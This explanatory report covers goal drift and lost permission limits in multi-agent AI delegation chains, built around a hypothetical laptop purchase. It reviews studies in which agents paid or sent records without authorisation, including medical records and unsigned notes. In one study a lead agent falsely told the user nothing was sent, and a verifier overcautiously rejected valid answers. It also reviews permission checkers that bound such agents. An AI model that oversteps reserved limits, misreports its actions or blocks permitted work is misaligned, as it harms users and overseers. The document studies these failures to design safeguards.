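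Agents can drift from their goal without outside pressure. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes drift as a temporary subgoal displacing the overall goal. In one of its examples, an agent identifies the actress it needs in its first search, then makes three more searches about the same film. In another, a verifier keeps rejecting answers that already meet the user's request, because its job is to let nothing doubtful through. Each action looks reasonable to an observer who knows only the subgoal.

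Shen and colleagues propose a separate steering agent that watches the work. At each update, it uses little compute to make a yes-or-no estimate of whether intervening could change the outcome, and it reasons at length only if the estimate is high enough. They train it by comparing what happens with and without an intervention from the same point. On seven question-answering benchmarks, the trained version improved results by 6.66 points with about one intervention per task. In a system of five cooperating agents, it added 5.34 points, whereas an untrained supervisor made the system worse. Adding an agent to watch the chain could therefore do harm if it lacks the skill to supervise.

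Counting how often agents depart from their subgoals gives a different result. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) reports that 10.2% of steps in its authors' own system left the acting agent's subgoal, compared with 37.7% in MetaGPT, an older multi-agent system. The comparison covers only seven tasks. This measure would also miss the verifier in Shen's example and the payment agent at 10:30, because both kept strictly to their assigned parts.

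### From one agent to a chain

IntentFlux tests single agents that can read the whole conversation, so applying its results to a delegation chain is an inference. Delegation could improve or worsen performance. A payment agent that receives a fresh brief for version 2, with nothing from version 1, may do as well as a model that gets the final task in one message. But if the sourcing agent includes its outdated €750 ceiling in the brief without the 200-laptop requirement behind it, the payment agent can't correct the figure. The experiments in which agents took over another agent's run make this risk plausible, but they tested inherited drift rather than a goal change that reached only some of the agents in a chain.

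### Asking for confirmation or going ahead

An agent that suspects the goal has changed can ask the manager to confirm the current goal, or it can act on its best reading. In IntentFlux's interactive test, which covers errands such as deliveries and travel bookings, the average score was 0.720 when the simulated user repeated the final goal and 0.594 when the user did not. The share of fully correct tasks stayed at 19%, so repeating the goal improved only partial results. In DynaRev, merging all the instructions into one current request raised one model's score from 0.647 to 0.718 and saved about five steps per task, but also restarting the browser lowered the score to 0.525. An agent should therefore restate the goal and keep the work that is still valid instead of starting again.

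Both experiments supplied the restatement. Neither tested whether agents know when to ask for one, and asking takes up the manager's time.

Stopping a payment requires less certainty than making one. At 10:21 the sourcing agent knows that the manager wants a different model. It may not know whether the manager meant to keep the full €150,000 budget or reduce it in proportion, to €90,000. The deposit is wrong in either case, so the agent can call off the payment at once and ask about the budget afterwards.

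The payment agent's choice at 10:30 is harder because it has heard nothing. Suppose the offer expires before the manager can answer, and losing it would cost the company €3,000 if the order still stood. Let p be the chance that the order has changed. Paying has an expected loss of p × €30,000, and waiting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × €3,000. Waiting is cheaper once p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. An agent may estimate p badly, which is a good reason to set the rule in the hand-off, as the firebreak does. The agent can go ahead with a search that it can repeat in a few minutes, and state in its next report which version of the goal it assumed.

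## Passing a new goal down the chain and settling the old duties

At 10:21 the sourcing agent knew that the manager no longer wanted 200 laptops of the old model. It could stop looking for them at once, but the payment agent was still waiting to pay the deposit. An agent that learns of a goal change therefore has a duty to the agents still working toward the old goal. Researchers have derived this duty both from shared goals and from agents' promises to each other.

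### The duty to tell partners

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990) describes an agent that keeps a goal until it believes that the goal is achieved or impossible, or that the reason for it no longer applies. This works for a single agent, but in a team, one member could privately conclude that the goal is pointless and drop it while the others carry on.

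Their joint intention theory, set out in *Teamwork* (1991), prevents this by changing what each partner is committed to. While the shared goal stands, each partner must be in one of two positions:

- It believes that the goal is still open and wants to achieve it.
- It believes that the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless, and wants all its partners to know.

A partner can decide on its own to stop working on the goal, but it must tell the others. Cohen and Levesque contrast a convoy with ordinary traffic. A driver in traffic can turn off without telling anyone, but a driver who silently left a convoy would leave the others lost or waiting. In the laptop order, the agents were buying 200 laptops because the manager wanted them. Once the sourcing agent learnt that this was no longer true, its remaining task under version 1 was to make sure that the payment agent knew.

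Telling everyone in a group of n members takes 2(n − 1) messages, because the member with the news messages the n − 1 others and waits for an acknowledgement from each. For the laptop order, which involves the manager and three agents, the total is six. If every recipient also had to tell every other member that it had received the news, the total would be n(n − 1), which is 12 for the laptop order and 380 for a group of 20.

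The theory strictly requires mutual belief: each partner believes the news, believes that the others believe it, and so on without end. If messages can get lost, no finite exchange achieves this, because the sender of the last message never knows whether it arrived. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem. Practical systems use an acknowledgement and a time limit instead.

Joint intention theory suits a team built by one company better than a chain of agents from several. A payment agent may serve a hundred buyers without sharing any buyer's goal of getting laptops. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, object that shared goals can give agents access to one another's private aims, and that a shared attitude fails if the agents don't fully trust each other. Their approach keeps each agent's goals private and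 connects agents through commitments.

### Why dropping a goal leaves the promise in place

In this model, a goal is inactive while an agent considers it and active while the agent pursues it. The agent can suspend the goal and resume it later. The goal ends when the agent achieves it, fails or gives it up. Other agents cannot see any of this.

A commitment is public, so both the debtor and the creditor keep track of its state. The table uses C3, the payment agent's promise to the sourcing agent to pay the deposit when the supplier asks for it.

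| State | What it means for C3 |
|---|---|
| Conditional | The supplier has not asked for the deposit yet |
| Detached | The supplier has asked, so the payment agent must pay |
| Pending | The payment agent has suspended the promise |
| Satisfied | The deposit has gone out |
| Expired | The supplier can no longer ask, for example because its offer has lapsed |
| Terminated | The sourcing agent has released the payment agent, or the payment agent withdrew before the supplier asked |
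| Violated | The payment agent withdrew after the supplier asked, or can no longer pay as promised |

Telang and colleagues specify that an action on a goal changes no commitments and an action on a commitment changes no goals. If the sourcing agent gives up version 1 at 10:21, C3 doesn't change state. The payment agent can't see that the sourcing agent has dropped the goal, so it has no reason to stop. The sourcing agent has to release C3 to end it without a breach.

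Agents can bring their goals and promises back into line by following what the paper calls practical rules. For example, a customer who wants a coffee promises to pay if a merchant serves one, and the merchant adopts the goal of making it. If the customer then loses interest, she cancels the promise under the "withdraw offer" rule, provided it serves no other goal of hers. If she says nothing, the merchant keeps making the coffee and she still has to pay when it arrives. When a creditor releases a debtor, the debtor stops working on what it had promised under the "abandon discharge goal" rule.

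The published rules prompt a creditor to release a debtor only while the commitment is conditional. Once the supplier has asked for the deposit, the sourcing agent may still release the payment agent, but no rule prompts it to do so.

Suspension is also restricted, because only the debtor can suspend a commitment. The sourcing agent therefore has to ask the payment agent to put the deposit on hold. The payment agent can agree without breaking its promise, even after the supplier has asked.

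Telang and colleagues prove that an agent following the rules eventually gets from any incoherent state to a coherent one, in which its related goals and commitments match, provided that no top-level goal switches between states forever. For example, if an agent in a coherent state has suspended a goal, it has also suspended the promises that served only that goal. The proof assumes that agents neglect none of their goals or commitments and eventually apply a rule that fits. It also assumes synchronous communication, so that both parties always see a commitment in the same state. It does not cover delegation.

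This guarantee would not have protected the deposit. It sets no deadline, so an agent might become coherent only after the money had gone. It also applies to each agent separately, so once the supplier has asked, a payment agent that has promised to pay and intends to pay is coherent, and it remains so after paying for the wrong laptops. A proof that agents will achieve their goals needs stronger assumptions about their abilities and persistence, and the paper leaves that proof for later.

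In practice, messages also take time to arrive. A release sent at 10:29 could arrive after the payment is made at 10:30, so the agents would need to have agreed beforehand which one prevails, as with the supplier's withdrawn offer.

### Calling for an account

A commitment specifies what an agent must do, but not what it must explain. Baldoni and colleagues define a separate relation for explanations, which can be written as:

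A(x, y, r, u)

In an accountability relation, agent x owes agent y an account of task u once condition r holds. The relation is inactive until r occurs, then becomes ready, which gives y the right to ask for the account. A request makes the relation engaged and obliges x to answer. Once x answers, the relation returns to ready, and y can ask again. The payment at 10:30 satisfied C3 and ended it, but if the hand-off included an accountability relation, at noon the sourcing agent could still demand an account of that payment.

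The agent that owes an account must be able to give one. In a bakery example, Sheila sets the price of bread according to the flour, but she doesn't see anyone make the dough, so she asks Bart, who bakes the bread, and Bart asks Mike, who kneaded the dough. The requests end with an agent directly responsible for the step. Likewise, the coordinator could explain the deposit to the manager only if the sourcing agent could get an account from the payment agent and pass it on.

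Baldoni and colleagues announce six rules connecting accountability with goals, although they name and define only five:

| Rule | When it applies | What follows | Example in the laptop order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be-Accountable | An agent with the right to ask has asked | The other agent adopts the goal of producing the account | The sourcing agent prepares a report on the deposit |
| Auditing | An agent needs an account for one of its goals and has the right to ask | It adopts the goal of asking | The coordinator asks whether any money has gone out before it reorders |
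| Activate | An agent needs an account but doesn't have the right to ask yet, and can bring about the missing condition | It adopts the goal of bringing the condition about | The coordinator obtains the manager's permission to inspect the payment |
| Alert | A task has failed and the relation is active | The agent that owes the account adopts the goal of reporting the failure, without waiting for a request | The payment agent reports that the bank rejected a transfer |
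| Treatment | The account is available | The agent in charge of the remedy adopts the goal of dealing with the problem | The sourcing agent obtains the correct bank details |

The Alert rule is easiest to follow in their example of building a house, where a contractor must prepare the site before any other work can start. Suppose the site floods:

1. The contractor fails to prepare the site and marks the shared goal as failed.
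2. The software that coordinates the organisation treats the failure as a request for an account, and obliges the contractor to provide one.
3. The contractor adopts this as a goal of its own and submits an error code for flooding.
4. It marks its duty to report as fulfilled, and the code becomes available to the engineer.

The Treatment rule then obliges the engineer, who has accepted responsibility for such problems, to get the water removed. The engineer marks the failed goal as released, and construction continues. If the code had indicated archaeological remains, the engineer would have had them removed and then reset the goal so that the contractor could try again.

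Alert would not have helped with the laptops, because it works only when a task fails and the deposit was on course to succeed. Auditing would have been more likely to help. If the hand-off had allowed the coordinator to request an account whenever the goal changed, the coordinator could have asked the sourcing agent at 10:21 how far the purchase had got. The sourcing agent would have had to ask the payment agent whether it had paid, and might have realised that it needed to stop the payment.

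However, the rules were designed to get information to an agent that needs it, not to distribute a new goal. Baldoni and colleagues show how to program the rules in three scenarios but don't measure how often the rules prevent failures. They leave cases where responsibilities change during the work to future research.

### From a hold to new duties

Tomašev and colleagues treat a goal change as one of several events that should start a cycle of "adaptive coordination". They recommend the cycle for tasks that are long or highly uncertain. Some triggers come from outside:

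- The delegating agent changes the specification.
- Somebody cancels the task.
- A resource becomes unavailable or its price changes.
- A more urgent task arrives.
- A security system detects a possibly harmful action.

Others come from the agent doing the work. It may perform badly, exceed its budget, produce an intermediate result that fails a check, or stop responding.

The delegating agent monitors the work for these triggers, diagnoses the cause, compares possible responses and decides how quickly to act. If there is time, it can look for another agent to take over. In an emergency, it uses a response prepared beforehand. It should also consider that moving work to another agent halfway through wastes some of what the first one has done.

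A changed order needs little diagnosis, because the coordinator already knows the cause. But a non-refundable payment that could go out at any moment is urgent, so the response should be ready in advance. For a delegation chain, it could have five steps:

1. Hold the affected work, starting with anything that nobody can undo. Work that both versions need can continue.
2. Notify every agent that holds a duty under the old version, giving the new version number and what has changed.
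3. Obtain an acknowledgement from each of them, and contact any agent that doesn't reply in time.
4. Settle the old duties. The creditors release their debtors, and the agents report what they have already spent, ordered or promised to outsiders.
5. Issue new duties that name the new version.

The last two steps should stay in this order. If the coordinator asks for 120 new laptops before anyone has released the payment agent from C3, the payment agent could have two valid instructions and pay two deposits. Holding the payment comes first because it is easy to reverse. If the change was a misunderstanding, the payment agent can reactivate C3 and pay a few minutes later, as long as the supplier's offer is still open.

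### The laptop order, minute by minute

The table compares the original events with what these steps would have required, assuming the hand-off contained C4, the sourcing agent's promise to tell the payment agent about a change within two minutes.

| Time | What happened | What the steps required |
|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | The manager changed the order | The coordinator stops its own work on version 1 |
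| 10:21 | The coordinator told the sourcing agent | The sourcing agent asks the payment agent to hold the deposit and tells it about version 2 |
| 10:22 | Nothing | The payment agent suspends C3 and confirms, and the sourcing agent reports this to the coordinator |
| 10:23 | Nothing | C4's time limit expires; if the coordinator has no confirmation, it contacts the payment agent itself |
| 10:24–10:29 | Nothing | The sourcing agent releases the payment agent from C3, declines the supplier's offer and reports any costs; the coordinator then issues duties for version 2 |
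| 10:30 | The payment agent paid €30,000 | The payment agent has no deposit to pay for version 1 |

With C4 in force, the sourcing agent is the only one in breach at 10:23. The coordinator had already passed on the change, and it would have breached a duty only if the hand-off had also required it to wait for confirmation and follow up when none came. The payment agent had no news to pass on, and it kept its promise under C3.

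The original hand-offs did not include C4, so the sourcing agent broke no explicit promise to notify anyone. Under joint intention theory, the sourcing agent would still be at fault, but only if it and the payment agent were partners in buying the laptops. If the payment agent merely sold a transfer service, that argument is much weaker. Including C4 in the hand-off makes the duty to notify explicit, so it doesn't depend on whether the agents were partners.

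C4 also leaves a gap. If the payment agent had paid at 10:22, the sourcing agent would still have been within its two-minute limit, and the company would have lost €30,000 without any breach. A shorter limit would reduce this risk but not eliminate it. Irreversible acts need a safeguard that doesn't depend on how quickly agents pass on the news.

### Acknowledge every message or check before paying

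One possible remedy is to require each agent to acknowledge a change only after every agent further down the chain has confirmed it. A simple receipt would not have helped here, because the sourcing agent could have acknowledged the coordinator's message at 10:21 and still told nobody. Under the stricter rule, the coordinator would have noticed by 10:23 that something was wrong, with seven minutes left to reach the payment agent. It would also have needed to know that the payment agent existed and how to contact it, which a coordinator often doesn't know if another agent made the hand-off.

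Alternatively, the payment agent could look up the current version of the order immediately before it pays. At 10:30 it would have found version 2, compared this with the version 1 in its instructions, and stopped, even though the sourcing agent had told it nothing.

The two remedies also differ in how many messages they need. An acknowledged change takes two messages per hop, so one change takes six across the three hops from the manager to the payment agent. A version check takes a query and a reply, however long the chain is. If the manager changes the order ten times before a single payment, acknowledgements take 60 messages and the check takes two. If the agent makes 50 payments and the order never changes, acknowledgements take none and the checks take 100. Either number is trivial for a €30,000 deposit. Checks become a burden only when an agent makes many small irreversible payments.

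The check protects the deposit better because it doesn't depend on the agent that failed. But it doesn't prevent wasted effort on reversible work. The sourcing agent's other helpers could spend all morning negotiating for the wrong laptops and find out only when somebody tried to pay. Acknowledgements stop that waste earlier, so a chain with substantial work in progress needs both acknowledgements and the check.

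A version check also takes less effort than the firebreak, because the payment agent consults a record instead of the manager. However, the record contains only changes that someone has entered, so it will still show version 1 if the manager has had second thoughts but hasn't told anyone. For a large payment, it may be worth asking the manager as well.

It would be risky to rely on the payment agent to question the deposit request on its own. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions that an agent carries out without question. In a long chain, this lets a small misunderstanding pass from one agent to the next. They want agents to challenge requests that are technically permitted but doubtful in context. But the deposit request didn't look doubtful, because the supplier, model and amount all matched the instructions, so only a compulsory check would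 have revealed the problem.

Under C3, however, refusing to pay after the supplier has asked is a breach, even if the version has changed. The agents can avoid this by adding the version to the condition:

C3′ = C(payment agent, sourcing agent, supplier requests deposit and version 1 is current at the time of payment, deposit paid)

If version 1 is out of date, the condition does not hold and the payment agent can refuse without breaking its promise.

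The manager could still change the order after the payment agent checks the record but before it pays. To prevent this, the system that holds the order has to check the record and authorise the payment in a single operation, or refuse changes until the payment is complete. The manager can then tell whether a change came before or after the payment.

### When the change comes too late

If the payment agent had paid at 10:15, C3 would already have been satisfied at 10:20. A release can't undo a satisfied commitment, so the agents would have to make new commitments to deal with the consequences. The sourcing agent could promise the coordinator that it will ask the supplier for a refund or for credit towards the new model. It should not promise to get the money back, because the supplier is free to refuse.

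The coordinator should report the €30,000 deposit on the old model before it orders the new one. The manager chose the new model without knowing about the deposit, and might prefer to keep the old order now that finishing it would cost €30,000 less.

The manager also has to decide whether the lost deposit counts towards the €150,000 budget, even if the hand-off already includes a rule on who pays for a cancelled order. If the deposit counts, the coordinator has €120,000 left for 120 laptops, or €1,000 each. If it doesn't, the limit is €1,250 each. An agent that chooses the higher figure without asking could spend €180,000 in total.

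### When two changes conflict

Suppose the company lets both the manager and the finance department change the order. At 10:20 the manager asks for 120 laptops of the new model, and at 10:21 finance cancels the purchase. The coordinator might hear from finance last and the sourcing agent from the manager last. If each follows the latest message it received, they will work towards different goals.

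A single agent or record should number the changes, and each change should specify the version it is meant to replace. If finance's cancellation specifies version 2, which is the manager's change, then finance knew about that change and overruled it. If both changes specify version 1, neither sender had seen the other's change, and someone with the authority to decide needs to resolve the conflict. Until then, the agents should hold all payments rather than follow whichever message arrived last.

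Under Telang and colleagues' formal test, an agent's commitments are inconsistent if their conditions can all hold together but the agent can't then fulfil all the commitments. Promises to buy 120 laptops and to buy none fail this test. But if finance had only lowered the budget to €90,000, the coordinator could satisfy both changes by buying 120 laptops at €750 each. The commitments would then pass the test, even though the manager might consider laptops at that price useless. The coordinator should therefore tell the manager and finance about the combined order before it spends anything.

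### When an agent has left the chain

Suppose the sourcing agent crashes at 10:20, just before the coordinator's message arrives. Tomašev and colleagues count an unresponsive agent as a trigger for reassigning its work, so the coordinator appoints a backup. If the backup takes over only the duty to buy laptops, it can't release the payment agent, because C3 names the sourcing agent as creditor. It needs the sourcing agent's claims too. The company, as the context of these commitments, could also transfer the claim or release the payment agent itself.

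The coordinator must also find out what work the missing agent had started. If the sourcing agent was the only one that knew it had delegated work to a payment agent, its replacement would not know whom to warn. Every agent that delegates work should therefore report the new agent's identity and contact details to the agent above it during the hand-off, rather than waiting until it leaves the task.

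A planned departure is easier to manage. Baldoni and colleagues expect accountability relations to be inactive or ready when agents leave properly, meaning that no request for an account is unanswered. The same principle can apply to commitments, requiring a departing agent to fulfil, transfer or obtain a release from each duty, and to transfer or release each claim. A crashed agent can do none of this, but C3′ still protects the deposit because the payment agent checks the version before paying and doesn't need to hear from the agent that hired it.

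## Keeping permissions and limits intact across hand-offs

A version check would have stopped the €30,000 deposit because the payment agent's goal was out of date. But an agent can also do harm while pursuing the current goal if it never learns which decisions the principal wanted to make personally. Suppose the manager had added at 10:00, "Ask me before paying anything we can't get back." The coordinator might shorten the order to "Buy 200 laptops for at most €150,000", and the sourcing agent might tell the payment agent to "Pay the supplier's €30,000 deposit". Both messages describe the work correctly but omit the instruction to ask first.

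### Why the goal survives and the limit doesn't

An agent notices a missing goal because it can't start work without one, but it can work without a missing limit, and the work may even go more smoothly. The agent can also often infer a missing goal from its tools and documents, but it can't tell from a payment tool that the manager wanted to approve its use.

*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with fictional medical records in which a limit was lost in a hand-off. A clinic's agents had to prepare a child's immunisation record, which a nurse would review before anything went to the school. The lead agent passed on both the task and the ban on sending, but a supervisor below it forwarded an empty message to two workers. One worked out the task anyway, wrote a plan that ended with sending the record to the school, and sent it. The other sent it again. Agents elsewhere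 in the team that had received the ban stopped at a draft. The lead agent finally told the user, wrongly, that nothing had gone to the school.

A hand-off can also mention a limit without presenting it as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied office tasks in which a reviewing agent had correctly found that an approval was missing. A model then wrote a hand-off, and an executing agent chose an action without seeing the policy. In one example, the hand-off called the missing security approval a formality that could wait until after the deadline. The executing agent acknowledged that the approval was missing and tried to send the document anyway.

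| What the hand-off did | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the finding on unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised the finding several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Folded the approval into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a similar earlier case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
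| Summarised it but kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeated summarising weakened the most hand-offs, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to about twice as many forbidden actions. A sourcing agent that wrote "check whether the manager needs to approve this" would make this second mistake. The rates of forbidden action depend partly on the experiment's instructions, which told the executing agent to trust the hand-off and not to stop for a mere caveat. They also ranged from 0% to 58% across the six model configurations in the main test.

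Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, found a similar loss in a simulated sales team. A finance manager says an 18% discount looks acceptable to them personally, but the pricing committee, which has to approve it, hasn't seen the request. Of the agents' first summaries, 146 could be scored. Of these, 137 dropped the manager's hedge, while none misstated the scope of the discount.

Only three of those summaries misstated whether anyone had made a decision, but errors became more common as other agents used them. The next agent had to choose one of four status values for the customer database, and none of them meant "one manager likes the idea". The decision status was wrong in 43 of 150 records. In 38 of the 150 runs, the customer received an email that misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval. Adding four fields to the database didn't help. Errors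 reached the customer in 12 of 30 runs with the extra fields and in 9 of 30 without them, a difference too small to show that the fields did harm.

### Single agents, peers and hierarchies

Xu and colleagues built MasDrift, a benchmark of 600 harmless office tasks, to measure how often such losses lead to actions the user had reserved. None of the tasks involves an attack or planted misleading instructions. Each task reserves about three actions on average, and 99% of the reserved actions are irreversible. In one finance task, the agents should check vendor payments and draft a batch, but they may not pay anyone until the user approves, even though they have tools for both drafting and paying.

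They ran the tasks in nine arrangements. In a peer network, any agent can hand work to any other. In a hierarchy, supervisors divide the work and the workers at the bottom carry it out. Five of the six model configurations use the same model for every agent, and the table gives averages across those five.

| Arrangement | Agents | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|
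| Single agent | 1 | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peer network | 2 | 87.0% | 0.8% |
| Peer network | 4 | 86.3% | 0.8% |
| Peer network with specialised roles | 4 | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| Peer network | 8 | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| One-level hierarchy | 3 | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two-level hierarchy | 7 | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Two-level hierarchy with specialised roles | 7 | 97.9% | 12.6% |
| Three-level hierarchy | 15 | 98.6% | 19.8% |

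Overall, unauthorised actions occurred in 0.7% of tasks in peer networks and 11.7% in hierarchies. Hierarchies also finished more of the work, so a company that compared only completion rates would choose the riskier arrangement. The third level is especially hard to justify, because it raised the completion rate by less than half a percentage point and the rate of unauthorised actions by about eight points.

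The number of workers doesn't explain the difference, since the network of eight peers had as many workers as the three-level hierarchy. Greater opportunity may explain part of it, because runs in the three-level hierarchy averaged about 69 tool calls, compared with 15 in the one-level hierarchy and 10 in the largest peer network. Workers in a hierarchy were also told to complete their assignment "end-to-end" and use every relevant tool, while peers were not. Xu and colleagues therefore treat each arrangement as a whole and don't attribute the increase to depth alone.

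Across all six configurations, 88% of lost limits disappeared at the first hand-off, and even in three-level hierarchies the share was 72%. The supervisors' hand-off template already included a heading for the user's authorisation boundary, but, like the extra database fields, the heading didn't guarantee that an agent would fill it in correctly.

However, lost limits don't account for most of the unauthorised actions. In the three-level hierarchy, Qwen3.7 Plus took a reserved action in 33.5% of tasks, but the model that judged the hand-offs found a lost or weakened limit in only 1.3%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 23.0% and 1.0%. The judge had caught 83% of the losses in a human-labelled sample, so missed losses alone probably don't explain gaps this large. Many workers apparently received the limit and acted anyway, and clearer hand-offs would not have stopped them.

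### A strong lead agent with weaker workers

In the sixth configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol led the work and the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano did the rest. Companies have a financial reason to combine models this way, because the expensive model handles only the planning. The table compares this team's results with those of teams that used only one model, with all results averaged over the four hierarchies.

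| Lead agent | Other agents | Limit lost or weakened | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | Sol | 46.5% | 1.0% | 99.1% |
| Sol | Nano | 50.9% | 24.9% | 98.1% |
| Nano | Nano | 1.7% | 9.4% | 97.6% |

The mixed team, in which Sol led Nano workers, took unauthorised actions more often than a team made up of either model alone. Sol often left the limit out when it restated the task. Sol workers rarely took a reserved action even without the limit, but Nano workers did so more often. When Nano led other Nano workers, it usually passed the limit on, so that team took unauthorised actions much less often than the mixed team.

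In one of the mixed team's tasks, a doctor wanted to sign a cardiology note before it went back to the referring physician. Sol's brief, about 1,700 characters long, asked for the note to be clearly marked for signature but didn't say that nobody could send it before the doctor signed it. Three Nano workers each sent the note to the referring physician, released it to the patient and filed it in an outside record system. A person might have inferred that an unsigned note should stay in the office, but the workers did not.

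Testing Sol alone would therefore have given a misleading picture of the mixed team's safety. If the laptop company replaced its payment agent with a cheaper model but kept the same coordinator, it would still need to retest the whole chain.

### Two ways to enforce a limit

Xu and colleagues compare two remedies. The source check tests every action against the user's original request:

1. Before work starts, a separate model reads the request and the list of tools. It writes a rule for each tool, giving the permitted scope and whether the agents may use the tool now, after approval or never.
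2. The system keeps these rules outside the delegation chain, so a poor hand-off can't alter them.
3. When an agent calls a tool, a checker decides whether the details match the scope, fall outside it or leave the matter unclear.
4. The checker applies the stricter of the two results.

The last step can be written as:

verdict = max(ρ, ζ)

Here, ρ is 0 if the call matches the scope, 1 if the match is unclear and 2 if the call falls outside it. Similarly, ζ is 0 if the agents may use the tool now, 1 if they need approval and 2 if they may never use it. The checker allows the call if the verdict is 0, sends the user a question if it is 1 and blocks the call if it is 2. With the manager's extra sentence in force, the deposit on the 200 laptops matches the order (ρ = 0) but needs approval (ζ = 1), so the checker sends the manager a question. It would do so even if both hand-offs had left the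 sentence out.

The carried permission starts from the same rules but sends them down the chain:

1. At each hand-off, a model reads the inherited rules, the subtask and the receiving agent's role, but not the original request. It can propose further restrictions.
2. Ordinary program code discards any proposal that would widen the permission.
3. When an agent calls a tool, the checker uses the rules that the agent inherited.

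Written with P₀ for the original rules and Pₖ for the rules after k hand-offs, the requirement is:

Pₖ ⊑ … ⊑ P₁ ⊑ P₀

Each set of rules can permit only actions that the previous set permitted. For example, the coordinator could let the sourcing agent spend up to €150,000, and the sourcing agent could let the payment agent pay one supplier up to €30,000. The payment agent could not then pay that supplier €40,000, whatever its instructions were.

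An agent might remove a permission that another agent further down the chain will need. If the coordinator treats sourcing as a search task and sets payments to "never", the payment agent can't pay the deposit even if the manager approves it.

The next table shows averages across the eight arrangements with more than one agent. Each cell lists the source check first and the carried permission second.

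| Configuration | Unauthorised actions without a remedy | With each remedy | Required calls blocked | Change in tasks completed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% / 0.0% | 2.9% / 16.0% | +0.7 / −6.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% / 0.0% | 1.4% / 54.5% | −1.9 / −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% / 0.0% | 0.7% / 7.1% | +1.1 / −5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% / 0.2% | 1.6% / 32.2% | −4.1 / −11.4 |
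| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% / 0.0% | 0.4% / 7.7% | −1.2 / −8.0 |
| Sol with Nano | 12.5% | 2.0% / 0.0% | 3.5% / 51.7% | −4.5 / −36.3 |

The carried permission almost eliminated unauthorised actions, but with Qwen3.7 Plus and the mixed team it blocked more than half of the calls the task required. The delegating agents restricted too much because they couldn't predict what the agents below them would need. A supervisor that still held a broader permission could issue a new one after a blocked call, but that would take another hand-off. The carried permission also used more computing than the source check, increasing the text the models processed by 16% to 42%, compared with 7% to 19%.

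The experiment had no live user and automatically approved every action that raised a question, which makes the source check look less effective than it was. When Xu and colleagues rescored the runs as if the user had refused each time, unauthorised actions fell to 0.1% or less. Refusing lowered task completion by up to a further 1.1 points in five configurations and by 5.8 points with Sol. The result in practice will lie between these extremes, depending on whether people read what they approve. Only 1% to 3% of tool calls raised a question, which should help prevent the alarm fatigue that Tomašev and colleagues expect.

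Prompting an agent to check whether an action is authorised can prevent a forbidden action, but it doesn't repair a defective hand-off. Sun and colleagues tested this with 64 hand-offs, running each one twice. The executing agent chose the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs without the prompt and 1.6% with it. However, 95.3% of the hand-offs were still defective, so an agent that later used one to write a plan or a report would inherit the defect.

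When the experimenters instead restored the full requirement, the share of executing agents that recognised it rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and none chose the forbidden action. In a related test, adding only a label stating that the action must stop reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero. Adding only a note that approval was missing left them at 73.4%, partly because the executing agents weren't required to stop for a caveat. The payment agent should therefore receive "Do not pay until the manager approves" rather than "Manager's approval outstanding".

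### When the original request is out of date

The source check protects the manager's request as it stood at 10:00, even after the request changes at 10:20. Without the extra sentence about asking first, the stored rules for the laptop order permit payments for 200 laptops of the old model, up to €150,000. The €30,000 deposit at 10:30 matches those rules, so the checker allows it. If the agents later try to buy 120 of the new model, the checker blocks the purchase as out of scope. The manager would lose the deposit and still not get the new laptops.

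The stored request therefore has to be versioned, and the checker has to use the version in force at the time of the call. If v(t) is the number of that version, the formula becomes:

verdict at time t = max(ρ under version v(t), ζ under version v(t))

At 10:30, v(t) is 2, the old model is outside the scope, and the checker blocks the deposit.

Only the principal, or someone the principal has authorized, should be able to issue a new version. If the coordinator could issue one by reporting that the manager had raised the budget, the rules would again depend on what agents tell one another. The manager's message should go straight to the system that stores the rules, which should verify who sent it. The manager may widen a permission this way, for example by raising the budget to €180,000, but a hand-off may only keep or narrow it. Agents could still put a payment on hold, since a hold only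 removes permission and the manager can lift it.

A new version should also start from the old rules. A model that wrote the rules from the manager's 10:20 message alone would drop the €150,000 limit and any instruction to ask first. Earlier approvals, however, should not carry over. If the manager had approved the deposit at 10:05, that approval should have lapsed at 10:20, because it concerned the old laptops.

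A carried permission can also go out of date. The payment agent's permission for version 1 would remain valid after 10:20, and narrowing it could not make it cover the new model. The company would have to withdraw it and issue another. The company could also make permissions expire quickly. If the payment agent's permission had lasted ten minutes from shortly after 10:00, the agent would have had to renew it before paying at 10:30, and checking the current order during renewal would have revealed version 2.

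This argument for a versioned request is an inference from how the checks work, because MasDrift tests only fixed permissions. Sun and colleagues also held permissions constant. They suggest using paired cases to test whether agents keep a requirement when nothing has changed and update it when a revision is justified. Such a test could also show how often a system misreads a change when it writes the new rules.

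### Credentials that name each party

A checker also needs to know who an agent is acting for. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulations, an employee asks an assistant an ordinary planning question. The assistant can't open the relevant records, so it passes the question to a specialist agent that can. The specialist has access to information that the employee isn't allowed to see. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have asked who wanted the answer and what that person was allowed to see, but it never did.

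Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad authority uses it on behalf of someone with less. Ma and colleagues changed the system so that the employee's verified permissions travelled with the request. In 20 new runs with one model, no restricted information reached the employee. All 20 runs produced an answer, but any text with a relevant keyword counted as one, so this doesn't show that the answers were good.

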